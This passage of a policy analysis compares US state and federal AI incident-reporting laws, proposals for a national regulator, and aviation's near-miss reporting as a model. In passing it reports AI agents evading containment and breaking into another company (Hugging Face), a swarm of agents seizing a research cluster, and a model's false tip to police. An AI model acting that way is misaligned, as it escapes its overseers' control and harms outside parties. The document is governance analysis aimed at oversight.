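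The state reports will be short. All three laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and each state's form must also record whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can write one text by Thursday and send it to all three states. If each filing took 20 hours of legal work at $1,000 an hour, the three would cost $60,000, or about 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million.

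Routine paperwork is likely to take more time. By default, a large developer must send each of the three states a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, or 12 summaries a year. A state might learn from these summaries about a dangerous weakness before it hurts anyone. The states don't require equivalent summaries for stolen weights or abusive customers.

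None of the states requires a second report once the developer understands the cause, though the developer may amend its first. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. Officials could receive three reports that repeat the same early guess about the water plant. The EU's Code requires regular updates and a final report, which seems far more valuable than saving a developer two extra filings.

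### When a federal report is enough

Each state can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own reporting duty, if the federal rule is at least about as strict. The conditions differ:

- In California, Cal OES may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow it does not also have to report to the state.
- In New York, the office may do the same, but the developer must send it a copy of every federal incident report at the same time.
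- In Illinois, the agency must list federal rules that qualify, but a rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits comparable to the state's.

New York's version is the best of the three because the developer writes one report that two governments can read. California's version could save developers a filing but leave the state without the information. Illinois's clause may never be used, because a federal rule that dealt only with incident reports would not meet its condition.

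No federal rule yet imposes a clear duty to report, but the clauses also cover guidance documents. Suppose the White House task force that is designing a reporting process publishes it as voluntary guidance, and California approves it. A developer that declared it would follow the guidance and then failed to would be breaking California law. The federal government and California could thus create a single binding reporting channel without a vote in Congress.

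Under these clauses, a report to one state does not satisfy another state's requirement, so a developer that has reported an incident in full to New York still has to report it to Illinois and California.

### The complaint about a patchwork

Critics say state AI laws force developers to follow a patchwork of rules, and that Congress should override them. The law firm Wiley made a mild version of this complaint in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), observing that New York had created "another unique state standard", with a 72-hour deadline where California allows 15 days. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that goes further and is meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

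New York and Illinois mostly copied California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called the result "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. She had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of its text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties by 90%. The original maximum for a first violation was $10 million.

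The reply is convincing for incident reports, because the definitions match and a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. The complaint is stronger for the other duties, such as the Illinois audits. It could also become stronger over time, because New York's office can write new rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation, and the state's requirements could start to differ from California's within a year or two.

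By copying California's definition, New York and Illinois also copied its gaps, a drawback that neither side mentions much. A theft of weights that hurts nobody, for example, will go unreported in all three states. ITPro describes New York's earlier bill as covering potential risks of serious harm before an incident happened. If New York had kept that rule, it would have begun collecting something like near-miss reports in 2027, and the other states could have seen whether the reports were useful or just numerous.

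### Sorting and checking reports in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, examines how California should put SB 53 into effect. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then verify what the developers claim. The study treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the state's work for years. It also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must build up its capacity to evaluate models. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

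Triage will be hard mainly because the public can use the portal too. The reporting threshold is so high that developers may send only a handful of reports a year, while the public could send thousands of complaints about chatbots. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and lets it choose whether to review the public's. Under this crude rule, Cal OES would not have to review a report from a company that discovers an AI agent inside its servers. A separate form for organisations that report an intrusion would solve much of this problem, and Cal OES could probably add one without new legislation.

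Checking a developer's account is harder, because SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand logs, interview engineers or test a model. The law does forbid developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Cal OES can compare the documents they submit. If a developer reports that an agent got past a control, officials can check whether the developer's last quarterly summary described that control as reliable. This can reveal a contradiction, but not an incident that the developer left out of both documents.

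The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions two recently signed laws that add outside checks on AI. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The announcement, made on 18 November, also presented recommendations that go much further. Under these, the state would set its own safety standards, expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

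The legislature would have to pass these proposals. If it widened the definition of an incident, developers would face one definition in California and another in New York and Illinois, at least until those states widened theirs. That inconsistency would be worth accepting to learn about stolen weights and break-ins. The shutdown power needs more care, because a developer that fears losing its best model for a month has a strong reason to describe an incident as minor. The state could reduce that fear by setting a strict test for shutdowns, such as continuing danger to people outside the company, and by making clear that promptly reporting a contained incident would not lead to a shutdown.

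## Proposals for a single national AI regulator

Unlike the three states, the federal government has no office with a clear legal role in receiving AI incident reports. Several federal bodies share oversight of frontier AI, and most can only advise. Three bills in Congress would put one main regulator in the Commerce Department, and the heads of three leading AI companies have asked for a single body to set standards.

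### The federal bodies in 2026

| Body | Work on frontier AI | What it can require of a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Tests models and writes guidance | Nothing; developers cooperate by agreement |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advises on attacks against AI systems | Nothing; NSA's binding orders cover national security systems |
| CISA | Helps defend civilian networks | Nothing specific to AI; its binding orders cover federal civilian agencies |
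| Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | Coordinates policy and is designing a reporting process | It has demanded that developers disclose incidents, but Congress has set no penalty for refusing |
| Commerce Department | Controls exports of technology | Limits on who may receive a model |

No law establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can easily change what the centre does. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and directed it towards national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

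*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and Hoefer notes that it is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks together. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. No statute backs these broad demands. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on control incidents is narrower and voluntary, including its channels for sharing near misses.

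The government can still stop a model. An executive order in June set up only voluntary reviews of frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But within weeks, officials had restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of worries about cyberattacks. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that escapes inside its developer's own laboratory.

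### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Around the start of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Because Maloy is a Republican, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties.

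| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest spenders | Advanced AI models | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company |
| Who would learn of a problem | An under secretary of commerce, and licensed outside assessors | Outside assessors and a Commerce regulator | Government evaluators working inside the company |
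| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders | Refusal of the approval a model needs before release | Blocked releases and emergency orders |
| Independence | The Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary | Regulator inside the Commerce Department | Regulator inside the Commerce Department |

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This would close the gap over stolen weights, but it might also require developers to report accidental access by their own employees.

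The bill doesn't define loss of control. If the term covers an agent that reaches the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in late May. If it covers only a model that nobody can shut down, OpenAI might never have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Congress or the under secretary would need to define the term before the rule could do much good.

FRONTIER would bring safety, security and misuse under one definition, one filing channel and one supervisor. The definition includes misuse where a model gives help that isn't publicly available with a biological or cyber weapon, and a catastrophe results. Enforcement would stay separate, because the under secretary could write rules and receive reports, but only the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who opted in, could sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each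 day it continues.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose test, because a model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass even with a 10% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. The developer would also have a strong incentive to estimate the benefits optimistically.

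Assessors would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone them down first. But an assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had already identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. That could lead assessors to protect themselves, as banks do when they file defensively, by reporting long lists of minor weaknesses.

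The Commerce Secretary would have the power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million. To issue an order, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This is a high threshold, and OpenAI's tests in early July would probably not have met it, given what officials could have known then.

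The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting, audits and transparency. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two proposals. At least at first, a federal regulator would therefore operate alongside the state offices, and developers would have to file with one more agency.

MONITOR is closer to the licensing of medicines, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. A licence lets the regulator act before the public is exposed to a model, but approval at release comes too late if the model causes trouble during testing, as OpenAI's research model did.

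SAFE deals with that problem more directly, because government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. CAISI could also require developers to keep humans meaningfully involved and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim against OpenAI. The main drawback is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

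None of the three proposals creates an independent commission. The president can fire a Commerce Secretary at will, and the Commerce Department also promotes American industry and exports. The department could easily end up helping a company sell a model abroad while deciding whether that model was safe. Carrigan linked this sort of conflict to poor performance in federal agencies.

### What the company heads want

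Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares the plans. All three executives want outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards, certify developers and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They also want the United States to lead.

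Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei proposes a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft. Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA, a private organization that American stockbrokers fund and a government agency oversees. His version would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Cooperation would be rewarded with access to AI models and markets.

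A FINRA-style body could pay salaries closer to what AI companies pay, which would help it recruit. But it would also depend on those companies for its income. FINRA collects fees from thousands of brokerage firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget, while an AI body might get most of its money from five or six developers. The government could reduce this dependence by setting the fees itself.

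Certification also needs reliable tests. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June relies on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A single regulator would not solve that problem, though it might be a sensible body to fund the missing research.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law that makes developers work with it. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Developers don't have to report incidents or give the institute their models before release, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous model.

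The MPs did not expect one regulator to solve all of these problems. They want a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but they list criminalising the misuse of models as a separate approach, alongside digital rights, targeted rules and an international convention. They would keep decisions about acceptable risk with ministers, who answer to Parliament. There is a good case for this, because testers can say how likely a model is to help someone make a toxin, but they have no special expertise in deciding how much of that risk the public should bear.

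The committee also points out that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could block a company from selling a model in the country, but it could hardly stop a test in California. A British power to halt models would therefore be more effective against misuse by local customers than against accidents in foreign laboratories.

Australia's government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Even a regulator with modest powers would give developers a clear place to send their reports.

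### The argument for one body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out many of the points in this debate in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They were writing about international bodies and drew on the history of other international regimes. A central institution can avoid duplicated work, carry more political weight and stop forum shopping, in which a company or country picks the most lenient venue. But it may be slow to set up, hard to change and vulnerable to capture. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering related issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

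The case for a single national regulator starts with the shortage of experts. If only 60 people who understand how frontier models fail were willing to work for the government, four agencies with 15 each would struggle to cover every speciality, while one agency could have a proper team for each. This is a good argument for sharing experts, but that doesn't require a single regulator, because CAISI could lend staff to whichever agency was handling a case.

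Pooling also increases the risk of capture, since a developer has only one office to win over. Developers' lobbying gives some grounds for concern. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. That is one journalist's reading, but the draft fits poorly with Amodei's call for an agency with the power to block releases. Critics quoted by The Next Web worry instead that heavy certification would favour large companies because start-ups can't afford the lawyers.

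The next premise is that there are very few frontier developers. One supervisor could know each of them well, and companies couldn't shop around for a regulator, as banks have done. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched to the regulator of savings banks in 2007, the year before it was rescued by a takeover. But FRONTIER would leave some room to shop around even with one regulator, since each developer would choose its own assessor.

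A single regulator leaves no second agency to catch its mistakes. If two agencies each miss 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But a second agency also means that more safe models are held up. If each agency wrongly blocks 10% of safe models and either can block a release, 19% are held up. The benefit of a second agency disappears if both rely on the same test results from the developer. A second reviewer is worth having mainly when it does its own tests and the harm from a miss would be very large.

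FRONTIER, by contrast, would make its emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by several departments, but it would leave the decision to one cabinet member. If that person were slow, distracted or too friendly with a developer, the rest of the federal government would have to wait. State laws that stay in force would be a partial backup.

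Supporters of a single regulator can also argue that evidence about safety, security and misuse is linked, as in the logs of the Hugging Face break-in. This argument is strongest if agencies share information poorly, and the record of the American chemical programmes suggests they often do.

As in the multi-task model, urgent security work could crowd out slower work on safety. The signs so far point that way. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, the FRONTIER Act's regulator would be an Under Secretary for AI Security, and an intelligence chief runs the White House task force. Names are weak evidence, and Britain's institute still studies loss of control, but these signs add to the case for giving safety staff a protected budget.

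### Learning from reports and punishing failures

American aviation deliberately keeps these two jobs separate. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood the approach instructions, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

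The FAA started a programme to collect reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots had an obvious reason to hesitate, since the FAA could suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
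2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may telephone the person for details.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the person's name, with a date stamp, and keeps no copy.
4. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous report to a public database.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone. When it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar or a witness, it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years, and it doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, but the volume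 of reports shows that people in aviation trust it.

CAISI is the closest American counterpart to NASA, since it has technical staff and can't punish anyone. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft bill that preceded FRONTIER would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, whose standards would have stayed voluntary. FRONTIER moved the reports to an under secretary who writes binding rules and whose superior can suspend models. It also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the same reports and sue over violations, so the formal separation between learning from incidents and enforcing rules would mean little in practice. SAFE would go further by giving CAISI regulatory powers. Congress might then have to create another neutral body to collect reports of near misses.

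The aviation rules would sort AI cases fairly well. If a firewall stopped an agent from opening an internet connection and the developer reported it to CAISI within ten days, CAISI would warn other developers about the weakness, and the enforcement office couldn't fine the developer for that lapse. OpenAI could have claimed the same protection for the suspicious activity it found on 27 June 2026. Its claim would have been weaker after it restarted the tests on 7 July, because by then it had seen its agents get around their limits more than once. The protection wouldn't cover an actual break-in at another company, just as it doesn't cover accidents in aviation, and the developer would have to report the break-in to the regulator.

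The ten days also need a suitable starting point. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the ten days ran from the event, a developer that detected it late would lose its protection and might then choose not to report it. Counting from discovery instead would give developers nothing to gain by looking harder. The FAA counts from when the person knew or should have known about the event.

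Waiving penalties would matter less to AI companies than to pilots, who can lose their careers. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion. Developers probably fear lawsuits more. GovAI has recommended testing safe harbours, and a House subcommittee included protected disclosures in its plan for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a near-miss report in court but require the company to keep the underlying logs, which plaintiffs could still demand. The law already treats crash investigations similarly. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report to win damages, but they can collect the facts themselves.

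Anonymity is much harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. But if CAISI described a swarm of agents that shared a message board and took over a research cluster, most people in the field would guess which company it was. An AI scheme would have to rely on legal protection instead, and publish some lessons without the details that identify the company.

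An engineer may also fear an employer more than a regulator. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and Hashim and Irwin quote one of them as believing they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. FRONTIER's July text lets any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules. An engineer who knew, before any incident, that a company had misled its assessor would have no clear way to report it.
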